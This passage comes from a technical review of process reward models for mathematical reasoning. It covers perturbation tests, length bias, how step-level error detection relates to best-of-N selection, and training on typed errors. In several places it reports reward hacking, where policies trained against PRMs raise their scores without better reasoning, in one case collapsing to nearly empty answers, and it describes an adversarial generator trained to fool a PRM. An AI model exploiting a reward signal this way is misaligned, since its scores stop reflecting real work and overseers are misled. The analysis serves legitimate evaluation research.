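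Accuracy on ordinary solutions does not reliably reveal this weakness. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules for combining step scores to choose among solutions. The mean performed slightly better, but the paper adopted the minimum for the same reason as Jia and colleagues, that a solution is only as sound as its weakest step. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score works best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum work better for those trained on human or critic labels. Shihab and colleagues used the mean for every PRM, so their results may not apply to a system that combines the same PRM's scores differently.

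### Changes of wording and changes of meaning

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tests harmful changes as well as harmless ones. GPT-4o altered solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, then checked that each alteration was of the intended kind. The paper scores each solution by its lowest step score for the Qwen PRM and by its last step's score for the Skywork PRM. The table shows the average change in score.

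| Change | Should the score fall? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | no | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier | no | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| More concise | no | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | no | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with another question | yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
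| Question removed | yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes of style barely move the scores, which shows only that the PRMs are consistent. In one published example, a step divides 8*x* = 12 by 4 and concludes that *x* = 3, when the correct value is 1.5. The wordier version makes the same mistake, so a PRM that gave both versions 0.95 would pass. The checking may also make the PRMs look slightly better than they are, because Tiwari and colleagues inspected by hand only the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5. If a rewording accidentally introduced an error and the PRM missed it, the pair would count as a success and probably stay in the set.

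Scores respond much less consistently to changes of meaning. The Qwen PRM's score usually falls sharply when a false assumption is added, but Tiwari and colleagues' plots show that many altered solutions keep almost their full score. As a rough estimate, if every score either fell by 1 or stayed the same, an average fall of 0.78 would mean that 22% of the false assumptions went undetected.

It is unclear whether Skywork's or Qwen's PRM better detects that a solution belongs to another question. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's reliably penalises the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, and that Qwen's largely fails to detect it, but their averages suggest the opposite. Skywork's mean change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more.

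Other differences between the two PRMs may come from how their step scores were combined. If a false assumption in the middle of a solution gives even one step a low score, the minimum score falls, but the last step's score may not change. The starting scores matter too, since a score of 0.3 can't fall by more than 0.3.

Current PRMs appear to check some relations between a solution and its question but miss others. Changing the numbers in a question leaves the solution just as fluent, yet the Qwen PRM's score falls by 0.85 on average. Tiwari and colleagues' results therefore don't fully support their conclusion that these PRMs mainly detect fluent text instead of verifying reasoning.

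*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in Skywork and RLHFlow reward models. Deleting the question changed the scores little, while altering its numbers changed them most. In one test, a small Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions per problem. Average accuracy over four sets of problems was 66.5% when the PRM was given the question, 66.1% when it wasn't, and 64.4% when no PRM was used.

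Xu and colleagues infer that reward models judge coherence more than they understand the problem. But every solution in those comparisons was written for the same question, and solutions often restate the information they use. A PRM could therefore rank them well without the question and still fail to detect a solution to the wrong problem. The models' strong response to altered numbers also suggests that they use the question when they have it.

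### A disagreement about length

An earlier paper, *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), conflicts with the finding that wordiness hardly matters. It found that steps consistently got higher scores when lengthened by duplicating their text or by having a DeepSeek model reword them. People judged that 95.3% of the 300 reworded pairs they checked kept their meaning.

The two studies' results disagree but may not contradict each other, because the studies used different solutions and altered them differently. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, did not include word-for-word duplication. Running both sets of changes through the same PRMs would easily settle the question. Even a tiny preference for length could matter in best-of-N selection, where a solution that scores 0.982 is chosen over one that scores 0.981.

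Zheng, Zhu and colleagues also developed a correction for length. On solutions by Llama 3 70B, it raised best-of-16 accuracy from 57.9% to 61.5%, while a length penalty alone raised it only to 58.2%. The correction also cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 440 to 258 tokens, but this is weak evidence of the original bias because the correction explicitly penalizes length.

Correcting for length bias can also create the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which studies general reward models, found that an older model favoured verbose correct answers, while newer ones can penalise them. It proposes that length should make no difference when correctness is held fixed, which is a sensible standard for PRMs too.

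### A preference for similar patterns

A PRM might also favour a style of reasoning. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) takes the responses that PRMs selected on mathematics and programming tasks and calculates how strongly each response activates each weight of a reference model, multiplying the size of the weight by its gradient. It then compares these activation patterns between the two subjects.

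| Mathematics responses | Programming responses | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Not selected by a PRM | Not selected by a PRM | 26.75 |
| Selected by a PRM | Not selected by a PRM | 29.07 |
| Not selected by a PRM | Selected by a PRM | 29.42 |
| Selected by a PRM | Selected by a PRM | 30.95 |

Selection makes the responses more alike, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a preference for similar underlying patterns. They also show a case in which responses that revisit earlier work scored higher. The comparison doesn't measure how similar these patterns are to the PRMs' training data, so it doesn't show whether the PRMs favor familiar patterns.

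The comparison also does not hold correctness fixed. The PRMs improved accuracy on most of the programming tasks, so the selected responses were more often correct, and correct responses may resemble one another. A controlled version would add a rethinking remark to some correct and some flawed solutions, without changing the mathematics, and measure whether their scores rise.

### When a harmless change is not harmless

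Shihab and colleagues treat any change in score after adding a restatement as unjustified, because the answer is still correct. By PRMBench's definition of redundancy, however, the added step is faulty and should get a low score. Math-Shepherd's average score fell by 0.027 when Shihab and colleagues added steps. Whether this small drop is a failure or a success depends on whether the score should measure only validity or also discourage padding. Scoring validity and redundancy separately, as ReasonEval does, avoids this conflict.

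When a check added to a solution could have exposed a mistake but succeeds, a higher score may be justified. An evaluator who treats the rise as inflation would penalise the PRM for using evidence from the check.

Of the three EST-PRM changes, reordering is the most likely to make the reasoning invalid. Three annotators reviewed 500 altered solutions and found invalid reasoning in 11.3% of the reordered ones, 3.6% of those with added steps and 1.1% of those with confident phrases. A program had tracked the dependencies between steps, but it evidently missed some. Checking the final answer would not reliably catch such cases because, as *StrictPRMBench* points out, even deleting a necessary step can leave the answer unchanged.

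Some supposedly harmful changes are doubtful too. One of Tiwari and colleagues' examples adds to a solution about remainders the assumption that *a* and *b* are both greater than 20. If no later step uses the assumption, the original argument still works. A strict judge should flag the addition, but it is debatable how far the score for the whole solution should fall.

### Compared with labelled errors

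Testing with controlled changes requires fewer labels, because an evaluator only has to establish how two versions of a solution relate, not whether every step is correct. Comparing each solution with an altered version of itself also largely cancels out differences in difficulty between problems. But people still have to check a sample of the altered solutions and justify how each change should affect the scores.

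The main weakness of these tests is their limited coverage. Neither EST-PRM nor *Reward Under Attack* turns a sound argument into a circular one or removes a necessary condition, although these were the errors on which models were furthest behind people in PRMBench. A PRM could pass every test in both and still miss most such errors. A fixed list of changes also can't cover everything a policy might learn to write, and Tiwari and colleagues found that optimising against a PRM can raise its scores without improving the reasoning.

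The tests are also more useful for diagnosing a PRM than for protecting a system that uses one. Shihab and colleagues tried three simple ways to flag altered solutions. The best combined Math-Shepherd's score with a critic's. It flagged 19% of solutions with added steps and 34% of reordered ones, and wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of ordinary solutions. But it required the original solution's score for comparison, which a system that receives only the altered version doesn't have.

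## Comparing step-level scores with the choice of right answers

Song and colleagues found almost no relation between how well PRMs detected faulty steps in PRMBench and how well they chose answers, although one would expect the two abilities to go together. They took the mismatch as a sign of potential reward hacking, in which a language model learns to get high scores without reasoning well. They had too little data to support either conclusion, but other experiments do show that a reward model can choose answers well and still be poor at finding errors.

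### The best-of-8 comparison

QwQ generated eight solutions to each problem. For each PRM, Song and colleagues multiplied the step scores within each solution, took the solution with the highest product, and checked its final answer. Their main comparison covers seven PRMs on the problem sets MATH and OlympiadBench. An appendix adds GSM8K and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions.

| PRM | PRMScore | Right answers, two sets | Right answers, four sets |
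|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 74.3% | 83.8% |
| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | 52.0 | 72.8% | 82.9% |
| MATHMinos-Mistral-7B | 54.2 | 73.7% | 83.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 73.0% | 83.2% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 72.7% | 82.9% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 75.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.4% | 83.3% |

They summarise the relation with Somers' D, which compares the PRMs two at a time. A pair agrees if the PRM with the higher PRMScore also picks more right answers, and disagrees if it picks fewer. With $n_+$ pairs that agree, $n_-$ that disagree and $n_0$ that tie on right answers only,

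$$D = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n_+ + n_- + n_0}.$$

D is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For example, on the two sets, Skywork beats Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval on both measures, so the rankings agree on those two pairs. ReasonEval has a higher PRMScore than Math-Shepherd but picks fewer right answers, so the rankings disagree on that pair. For these three models, D is therefore (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

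Song and colleagues report three values. The last column, which is not theirs, gives the standard deviation D would have if the two rankings were unrelated.

| Judges | Problems | Somers' D | Standard deviation by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 PRMs | MATH and OlympiadBench | −0.05 | 0.32 |
| 13 PRMs | all four sets | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 13 prompted language models | 800 problems from the four sets | −0.15 | 0.21 |

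The paper highlights the −0.05 and reports the other two values only in an appendix. Seven PRMs make 21 pairs, and −0.05 means that the two measures order 10 pairs the same way and 11 the opposite way, which is as close to zero as the value can get without a tie. All three values are within 1.4 standard deviations of zero, so they are compatible with no relation and also with a moderate one.

### How little it takes to change the result

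Averaging over all four sets of problems instead of two raises D for the same seven PRMs from −0.05 to about 0.2. Leaving out Math-Shepherd on the original two sets has the same effect. Leaving it out of the thirteen PRMs raises their D from 0.28 to 0.45. Skywork-PRM-7B matters even more, because D for the seven would be −0.52 with its original PRMScore of 36.2.

The PRMs also differ very little in how often they pick right answers. The thirteen models' averages over the four sets range from 82.6% to 84.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.53 points, compared with 6.41 for PRMScore. Song and colleagues interpret the wider spread of PRMScores as greater sensitivity to differences in reasoning. Spread alone can't establish that, because a badly placed threshold also spreads PRMScores out. Sensitivity depends on how large the differences between models are compared with the measurement error.

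For the prompted language models, the error is easy to estimate. With 200 problems from each set, one model's average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the standard deviation between the models is only 0.91. The errors partly cancel when two models judge the same solutions, but many of these gaps are still too small to rank anyone by. MetaMath-7B, whose verdicts on PRMBench contained no information about which steps were faulty, picked 80.9% right answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a PRMScore of 66.0, picked 80.4%. (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came first on both measures.)

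The majority-voting baseline is also oddly low, at 72.9% on these 800 problems, eight points below MetaMath-7B. If MetaMath-7B was choosing more or less at random, a typical single solution was right about 81% of the time, and a vote among eight such solutions should rarely do much worse than that. Perhaps answers written in different but equivalent forms split the vote. The comparison lacks a random-choice baseline, which would show how much any of these judges contributed.

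### Whether the mismatch reveals reward hacking

The experiment involved no training, and QwQ wrote its solutions without seeing any PRM's scores, so it could not learn to exploit them. Selection can exploit a PRM's mistakes only in a weaker sense, by picking a solution whose error the PRM missed. Detecting this would require increasing the number of samples to see whether accuracy falls, or checking the reasoning in the chosen solutions. Song and colleagues kept the number at eight and checked only the answers.

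Their main example is that Math-Shepherd has the lowest PRMScore of the group but picks more right answers than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. If the worry is that PRMs let bad steps through, Math-Shepherd is also the wrong PRM to cite, because it flags a larger share of PRMBench's negative steps than any of the other PRMs. Its PRMScore is low because it raises many false alarms.

That kind of mistake can be harmless in best-of-N selection. Suppose someone squares every score a PRM gives. A step at 0.6 drops to 0.36, so at a threshold of 0.5 it is now flagged instead of accepted, and PRMScore can fall sharply as a result. But the product of the squared scores is the square of the old product, so the PRM ranks the solutions in the same order and the chosen answers don't change.

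Thresholds are only part of the explanation, though. Ranking the thirteen PRMs by Youden's index instead of PRMScore moves Math-Shepherd from last place to ninth, but D is still only 0.21. The index depends on the same thresholds, so a proper test would use the area under the ROC curve, which requires the raw scores.

A simpler explanation is that the PRM's choice often doesn't matter. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every PRM gets the same result. Suppose the answers are mixed on 20% of problems. A PRM that picks a right answer on 70% of those will beat one that does so on 60% by two percentage points overall. On GSM8K, at least one of QwQ's eight answers was right for 98.9% of problems, and all thirteen PRMs scored between 95.8% and 97.1%.

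### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Zhang and colleagues make the most direct case against relying on best-of-N. Best-of-N rewards a right answer however the solution reached it, while a PRM is supposed to penalise faulty steps. They sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and had people check some of those with right answers. Many contained errors, and these were more common on harder problems, as ProcessBench also shows.

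They conclude that a good PRM may lose points for giving such solutions low scores. This is true only when none of the solutions to a problem is sound. Imagine eight solutions to a hard problem, all with a faulty step, of which three reach the right answer. A PRM that detects every fault has no sound solution to choose. If it ends up choosing at random, it will be right three times in eight, and a model trained on final answers could easily do better. If one of the eight is sound, however, its answer must be right, so the perfect PRM chooses it and loses no points. When none is sound, it is debatable whether anyone should want a PRM to make the "right" choice.

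Real PRMs are far from this ideal. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM located the error in the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a faulty step. The table shows these rates, pooled over all 521 solutions, alongside two other results from the same paper. The best-of-8 column is an average over seven sets of problems, on which majority voting got 66.2%.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 | Errors located behind right answers |
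|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 64.9% | 26.6 | 12% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 64.2% | 31.5 | 14% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8% | 42.1 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 64.9% | 56.5 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 73.5 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 78.3 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 68.9% | 38.9 | – |

In the last row, an outcome reward model chose answers almost as well as the best PRM, but its F1 for finding errors was half the PRM's. So good selection doesn't require good error detection. The first four rows also support this, since their F1 scores differ by 30 points but their selection accuracy differs by less than one.

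But better detection does go with better selection in this table, at least among the top PRMs. For all eleven PRMs in the paper, Somers' D between the two measures is about 0.45, higher than the three overall values for PRMScore (−0.05, 0.28 and −0.15). Most of this association comes from the two released Qwen PRMs, which lead on both measures. Without them, Somers' D drops to about 0.17.

Zhang and colleagues also found that best-of-8 and ProcessBench gave opposite rankings for PRMs trained on three kinds of labels. Monte Carlo labels did best on best-of-8 (65.9%), followed by a critic's labels (65.3%) and human labels (64.9%), while on ProcessBench human labels came first and Monte Carlo labels last. However, the best-of-8 scores differ by at most one point. A fourth PRM, trained on the older Math-Shepherd data, came last on both measures. Across all four PRMs, the two measures give the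 same order for three of the six pairs.

Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, and a low score there can determine the score of the whole solution when step scores are combined by product or minimum. Zhang and colleagues infer that optimising PRMs for best-of-N has made them more like outcome reward models. The cause may be simpler in some cases, because Math-Shepherd and EurusPRM were both trained on labels derived from final answers and could have acquired this pattern without anyone optimising them for selection. The pattern also doesn't guarantee good selection, since the two EurusPRMs came last on best-of-8.

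### Results from 2026

Gadetsky and colleagues compared ten PRMs on best-of-8, and all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Their own PRM, trained without labels, scored 60.1%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 60.6%, although its average F1 on ProcessBench in Zhang and colleagues' tests is 25 points higher than the unsupervised PRM's.

The rule for combining step scores may have hidden some real differences between PRMs. Gadetsky and colleagues score a solution by its last step alone, while Zhang and colleagues multiply all the step scores. Both used the same model to write the solutions, and three of their problem sets are identical or nearly identical. On those three, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B by an average of 3.0 points with the product and 0.7 points with the last step. Other details of the two experiments differ, so the rule may not be the only reason the margins differ.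 But a test that uses only the last score gives a PRM little credit for detecting an error in a middle step.

Selection can also improve while error detection stays the same. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained PRMs for problems with images to report how reliable each step score is as well as the score itself. They represent the estimate as a probability distribution with mean $\mu$, the usual score, and concentration $\kappa$, so that the uncertainty is

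$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

Two steps may both score 0.8 when one has $\kappa = 3$ and an uncertainty of 0.20 and the other has $\kappa = 63$ and an uncertainty of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.5, the PRM accepts both steps. When choosing among 16 solutions, however, Li and colleagues subtract a penalty for each solution's share of highly uncertain steps.

They compared this with ordinary PRMs built from the same four base models.

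| Base model | Change in best-of-16 accuracy | Change in step-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | +3.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.7 | +0.7 |

The largest gain in choosing right answers came with a slight fall in F1. Better scores and the penalty may each explain part of the gain, but this comparison doesn't separate their effects. F1 can't reflect the penalty, because it counts only whether each score is above the threshold.

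### Search and reinforcement learning

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* is one of the few papers that report all four kinds of result for the same PRMs. Its method estimates, after each step, the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error. Human labels are used to train the intermediate estimates, and the correctness of the final answer is used to train the last one. The paper also tests training with each kind of label alone.

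| Training labels | Best-of-N | Beam search | Reinforcement learning | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 59.8% | 58.3 |
| Final answers only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 61.6% | 56.2 |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 65.8 |

Adding step labels to the final-answer labels improved best-of-N by only 0.2 points, but it improved beam search by 2.7, the trained policy by 3.8 and ProcessBench F1 by 9.6. Best-of-N alone would therefore have made the step labels look like a waste of money. ProcessBench alone would also have been misleading, because the PRM trained only on step labels scored higher there than the one trained on final answers but did worse in best-of-N, beam search and policy training.

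Across the seven versions of the paper's PRM, Somers' D with F1 is 0.19 for best-of-N, 0.43 for reinforcement learning and 0.52 for beam search. This order makes sense, because search and training use scores for intermediate steps, while the best-of-N test used only the last step's score. But seven versions of one design provide only weak evidence for this pattern.

A conventional PRM trained on human step labels improved best-of-N selection but made reinforcement learning less effective. In best-of-N, it raised average accuracy from 64.4% for a single answer to 69.1%. In reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 59.2% on six sets of problems before training and 63.0% after training on final answers alone. With the PRM, it ended at 59.0%, even though the PRM supplied rewards only when every sampled answer to a problem was wrong.

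Gadetsky and colleagues give an even clearer example of selection accuracy failing to predict training results. They trained two PRMs on the same solutions, one with human labels and one without, and these scored 60.0% and 60.1% on best-of-8. When the PRMs supplied rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the policy trained with the PRM that used human labels collapsed in under 50 iterations, while the other policy completed its run with no sign of reward hacking. For the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the final accuracies were closer, at 45.8% and 47.3%, but the 45.8% comes from the last checkpoint before collapse.

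The evidence that PRMs encourage reward hacking comes from training runs. Neither PRMScore nor best-of-N accuracy can replace those runs, because a policy in training produces solutions that no fixed test set contains, such as the nearly empty answers that the human-labelled PRM scored highly.

### Which measure to use

Someone who only wants more right answers should measure exactly that, with the model that will write the solutions, the intended number of samples and the intended rule for combining scores. PRMScore is a poor substitute. Because most of the accuracy is there before the PRM does anything, it helps to report the share of the possible improvement that the PRM achieves:

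$$\frac{\text{accuracy with the PRM} - \text{accuracy of a random choice}}{\text{share of problems with any right answer} - \text{accuracy of a random choice}}.$$

If choosing answers at random gives 80% accuracy and choosing perfectly would give 92%, PRMs that reach 83% and 84% achieve 25% and 33% of the possible gain. An evaluator should also include majority voting and an outcome reward model, since a PRM that can't beat them isn't worth the extra resources for choosing answers.

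When the reasoning matters, as in a proof or a worked example for students, best-of-N accuracy can mislead. The evaluator should have experts check a sample of the chosen solutions and report how many are sound from start to finish. Step-level tests take less effort and can serve as a first filter, especially if they include solutions with right answers and faulty steps. PRMBench's categories help show which kinds of fault the reward model misses.

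For search, the natural test is to run a search with a fixed amount of computation, because a PRM can rank finished solutions well and still discard good unfinished ones. For reinforcement learning, step-level tests can rule out PRMs with obvious weaknesses, but the final choice needs short training runs with more than one random seed. During those runs, the evaluator should track solution length and accuracy on held-out problems. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or solutions shrink to a line or two, the policy is exploiting the PRM, even if the PRM did well on the other tests.

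## Training reward models on typed errors

If PRMs accept redundant and circular steps partly because their training labels mark such steps as correct, changing the labels should help. PRMBench scores by error type are available for three attempts to do this, and they show which types improved. Random flagging scores at most about 50 on any error type, so a score near 50 is no evidence that a model can detect that type of error.

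### Predicting the kind of error first

Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, argue that ordinary PRMs squeeze two judgements into one number: whether a step contains an error, and whether it helps to solve the problem. Their model, PathFinder-PRM, makes the two judgements in sequence. For step $s_t$ of a solution to question $Q$, a first pass predicts two labels and a second pass uses them to give the reward:

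$$(M_t, C_t) = f(Q, s_1, \ldots, s_t), \qquad R_t = f(Q, s_1, \ldots, s_t, M_t, C_t).$$

$M_t$ covers mathematical errors, such as bad arithmetic or a misapplied formula. $C_t$ covers conflicts with the question, earlier steps or established constraints. The model predicts both at once, so a mistake in one label can't influence the other.

Training requires a third label, correctness, which a step gets only if it has no errors and is a good move towards the solution. PRM800K's positive steps get (1, 1, 1) and its neutral steps get (1, 1, 0). For negative steps, Pala and colleagues used an open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, to determine which labels should be 0, and dropped the steps in which it found no errors. This gave about 345,000 samples. For another 55,000, they used solutions by a smaller Mistral model and kept only the samples whose new labels agreed with existing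 Monte Carlo labels.

The labelling instructions define the third criterion as simplicity and efficiency, and tell the model to fail a step on only one criterion where possible. Taken literally, they would give (0, 1, 1) to a step that miscalculates but takes an efficient route, which would teach the PRM to reward a false step. Pala and colleagues describe no rule that prevents this.

They also trained two simpler versions, one that predicts a single combined error label before the reward and one that learns only the reward. These are the PRMScores, next to those of the strongest earlier PRM of the same size.

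| PRM | Redundant | Circular | Soundness (average) | Missing condition | Trap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 49.0 | 55.1 | 71.0 | 57.6 | 69.1 | 65.5 |
| PathFinder-PRM-7B | 52.1 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 61.7 | 69.8 | 67.7 |
| One combined error label | 51.7 | 62.0 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 69.2 | 67.3 |
| Reward alone | 57.9 | 66.4 | 65.7 | 61.0 | 65.4 | 64.9 |

PathFinder beats the Qwen PRM mainly on circular reasoning and missing conditions, not on soundness. It scores about 20 points below the human volunteer on missing conditions, and its redundancy score is barely above what guessing can reach. Separating the two error types helps little here, since a single combined label gives almost the same total, but it raises F1 on ProcessBench from 67.0 to 69.5.

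The version that learns only the reward has the lowest total of the three but is clearly the best at detecting redundancy. One possible reason is that PathFinder's first pass keeps only the likelier label and ignores how uncertain it was. Suppose the model gives a repeated step a 25% chance of being wrong, a 35% chance of being correct but useless, and a 40% chance of being good. The reward-only version scores the step 0.40 and flags it at a threshold of 0.5. PathFinder first labels the step "no error", which has a 75% chance, and then scores it 0.40/0.75 = 0.53, so the step passes.

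PathFinder's training data overlaps with PRMBench. Most of the data comes from PRM800K, which is also the source of PRMBench's solutions, and Pala and colleagues don't mention trying to remove shared solutions. Their labelling instructions also include warnings about missing prerequisites, correct-looking statements with slight errors, and confident mistakes, which are three of PRMBench's categories. But overlap alone doesn't produce a high score, since the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scores only 58.3.

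The evidence that typed errors improve search is weaker than the average scores suggest. Pala and colleagues used each PRM to pick among eight candidates at every step, and PathFinder averaged 48.3% over six problem sets, compared with 45.5% for the reward-only version. The lead comes from AIME24, where PathFinder solved three more of the 30 problems, and AMC23, where it solved three more of the 40. On the other four sets together, the reward-only version is slightly ahead.

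PathFinder's lead over the Qwen PRM, which averaged 46.8%, depends on one test set, College MATH. Without it, the Qwen PRM leads by 48.3% to 46.9%. On College MATH, all the PRMs that Pala and colleagues trained score between 53.5% and 55.0%, while all the PRM results they copied from another paper lie between 35.5% and 41.0%. A gap that wide suggests that the two groups were tested differently.

### Fewer neutral steps

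Song and colleagues suggested training on fewer neutral steps but did not test this. Pala and colleagues came close to testing it without setting out to, because they trained one of their models on PRM800K alone and treated neutral steps as negative. Zheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the same dataset, starting from the same Qwen model, but treated neutral steps as positive.

| Neutral steps count as | Redundant | Circular | Missing condition | Soundness (average) |
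|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 48.6 | 47.8 | 52.9 | 62.2 |
| negative | 58.9 | 66.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 |

The gains are largest for circular and redundant steps, as expected if the neutral label is to blame. This is the best evidence so far for Song and colleagues' diagnosis, but the two PRMs also differ in architecture, number of training samples and the relabelling of negative steps. Relabelling neutral steps as negative also differs slightly from Song and colleagues' proposal to remove them. Removal would only stop a PRM from learning to give these steps high scores, while relabelling teaches it to give them low ones.

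A third option is to give neutral steps a middle value. Pisano and Navigli trained Llama 3.1 8B on PRM800K, first with the neutral steps labeled positive, then with their original labels and a loss that trains the model to predict a number instead of a class. The average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 45.3 to 46.9. The choice of loss made almost no difference on Math-Shepherd's data, which has only two labels, so the extra label probably accounts for the small gain. But ProcessBench doesn't count redundancy as an error, and Pisano and Navigli didn't test these PRMs on PRMBench because it overlaps with PRM800K.

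### Graded labels from puzzles

In their main method, Pisano and Navigli add the labelled moves from their planning puzzles to ordinary mathematical data. The graded labels penalise wasted effort as well as error. The puzzles also make explicit the conditions that must hold before a player can make each move.

When they added this data to Math-Shepherd's, the overall PRMScore of the PRM trained on it rose from 54.0 to 61.0. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B further on the new data, its score rose from 65.5 to 67.5. The Qwen PRM then flagged 39.2% of negative steps, up from 30.6%, but accepted 92.8% of positive steps, down from 95.4%.

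Pisano and Navigli also read 100 cases and concluded that the puzzle data helps PRMs notice when a solution sets up the problem wrongly, for example by imposing an unjustified constraint. They suggest that practice with preconditions carries over to ordinary reasoning. The Qwen PRM's results partly fit this, because its score rises by 2.6 points on missing conditions and by 1.3 on soundness. But the PRM that started from Math-Shepherd's data improves more on soundness than on missing conditions.

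A PRM trained only on the puzzles gave the most surprising result. It scores 59.1 on redundant steps, higher than any of the other PRMs in Pisano and Navigli's comparison, and 59.2 on missing conditions. Its overall PRMScore is 61.4, but its average F1 on ProcessBench is only 18.4. False alarms explain part of this difference, because PRMBench scores each step separately, while on ProcessBench one false alarm makes the PRM's answer for the whole solution wrong. The PRM accepts 81.4% of PRMBench's positive steps, and at that rate it would accept every step of a correct five-step solution only about 36% of the time.

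The puzzles themselves can't overlap with PRMBench. The same may not be true of the Qwen PRM's original training data, which isn't public.

### Labels from a change in the predicted answer

Lee and colleagues label a step by how far it moves a language model towards the right answer and away from wrong ones. If $A$ is the right answer and $\tilde A_1, \ldots, \tilde A_M$ are plausible wrong ones, the label for step $s_i$ starts from

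$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m \mid q)}.$$

This quantity is the contrastive mutual information. If a step raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.40 and lowers the probability of a single wrong answer from 0.30 to 0.15, then $r_i = \log 2 + \log 2 \approx 1.39$. A step that changes neither probability gets 0. Lee and colleagues then rescale the values so that the median step gets a label of 0.5. The method requires no continuations, so labelling takes 16% as long as it does with Monte Carlo estimation.

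The wrong answers are essential. With only the first term of the formula, the resulting PRM ranked steps worse than chance. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.419, compared with 0.765 for the full formula.

Lee and colleagues write that their reward penalises redundant steps, but the formula as printed uses only the question for comparison, leaving out the earlier steps. If a solution repeats a useful calculation, the repeat would therefore earn the same label as the original. The claim holds for repeats only if $q$ also includes the solution so far.

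The next table shows how much the planning data and the contrastive labels change each PRMScore, in points. The last row compares contrastive labels with Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions.

| Change in training | Redundant | Circular | Soundness (average) | Missing condition | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning data added to Math-Shepherd's | +2.1 | +5.5 | +8.7 | +5.1 | +6.1 |
| Planning data added to the Qwen PRM | +1.6 | +5.0 | +1.3 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
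| Contrastive instead of Monte Carlo labels | +12.7 | +10.7 | +23.3 | +15.4 | +19.7 |

Contrastive labels raise every score, with the largest gain on contradictions (30.2 points) and the smallest on circular reasoning. But a PRM trained on them scores only 50.2 on redundancy, about the same as random guessing. A PRM trained with a Monte Carlo label for the first step and contrastive labels for the rest scores 51.3.

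Much of the gain seems to come from fixing a PRM that flagged most steps. On the correct alternative solutions, the PRM scores 20.6 when trained on Monte Carlo labels and 47.1 when trained on contrastive ones. These solutions have no negative steps, and Lee and colleagues appear to average in a zero for that class, as Pisano and Navigli do for the PRMs they trained, which limits the score to 50. If so, the Monte Carlo PRM accepts only about 26% of the steps and the contrastive one about 89%. Lee and colleagues chose thresholds for the best F1 on each benchmark, but that F1 can't have been PRMScore, because accepting every step would have scored higher.

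The training solutions come from Math-Shepherd's collection, so training uses none of PRM800K's labels. Half of the problems are from MATH, which PRM800K also uses, so the training set and PRM800K may still share some problems.

### A generator that tries to fool the reward model

Fixed training sets contain only the errors that someone thought of or a particular model made. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) instead trains a second language model, the generator, to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the PRM accepts. Both models receive rewards for each attempt.

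| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | accepts | +1 | −1 |
| wrong | rejects | 0 | +1 |
| still correct | accepts | −1 | +1 |
| still correct | rejects | −1 | −1 |

Each model, with policy $\pi$ and starting policy $\pi_0$, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + c_H H(\pi).$$

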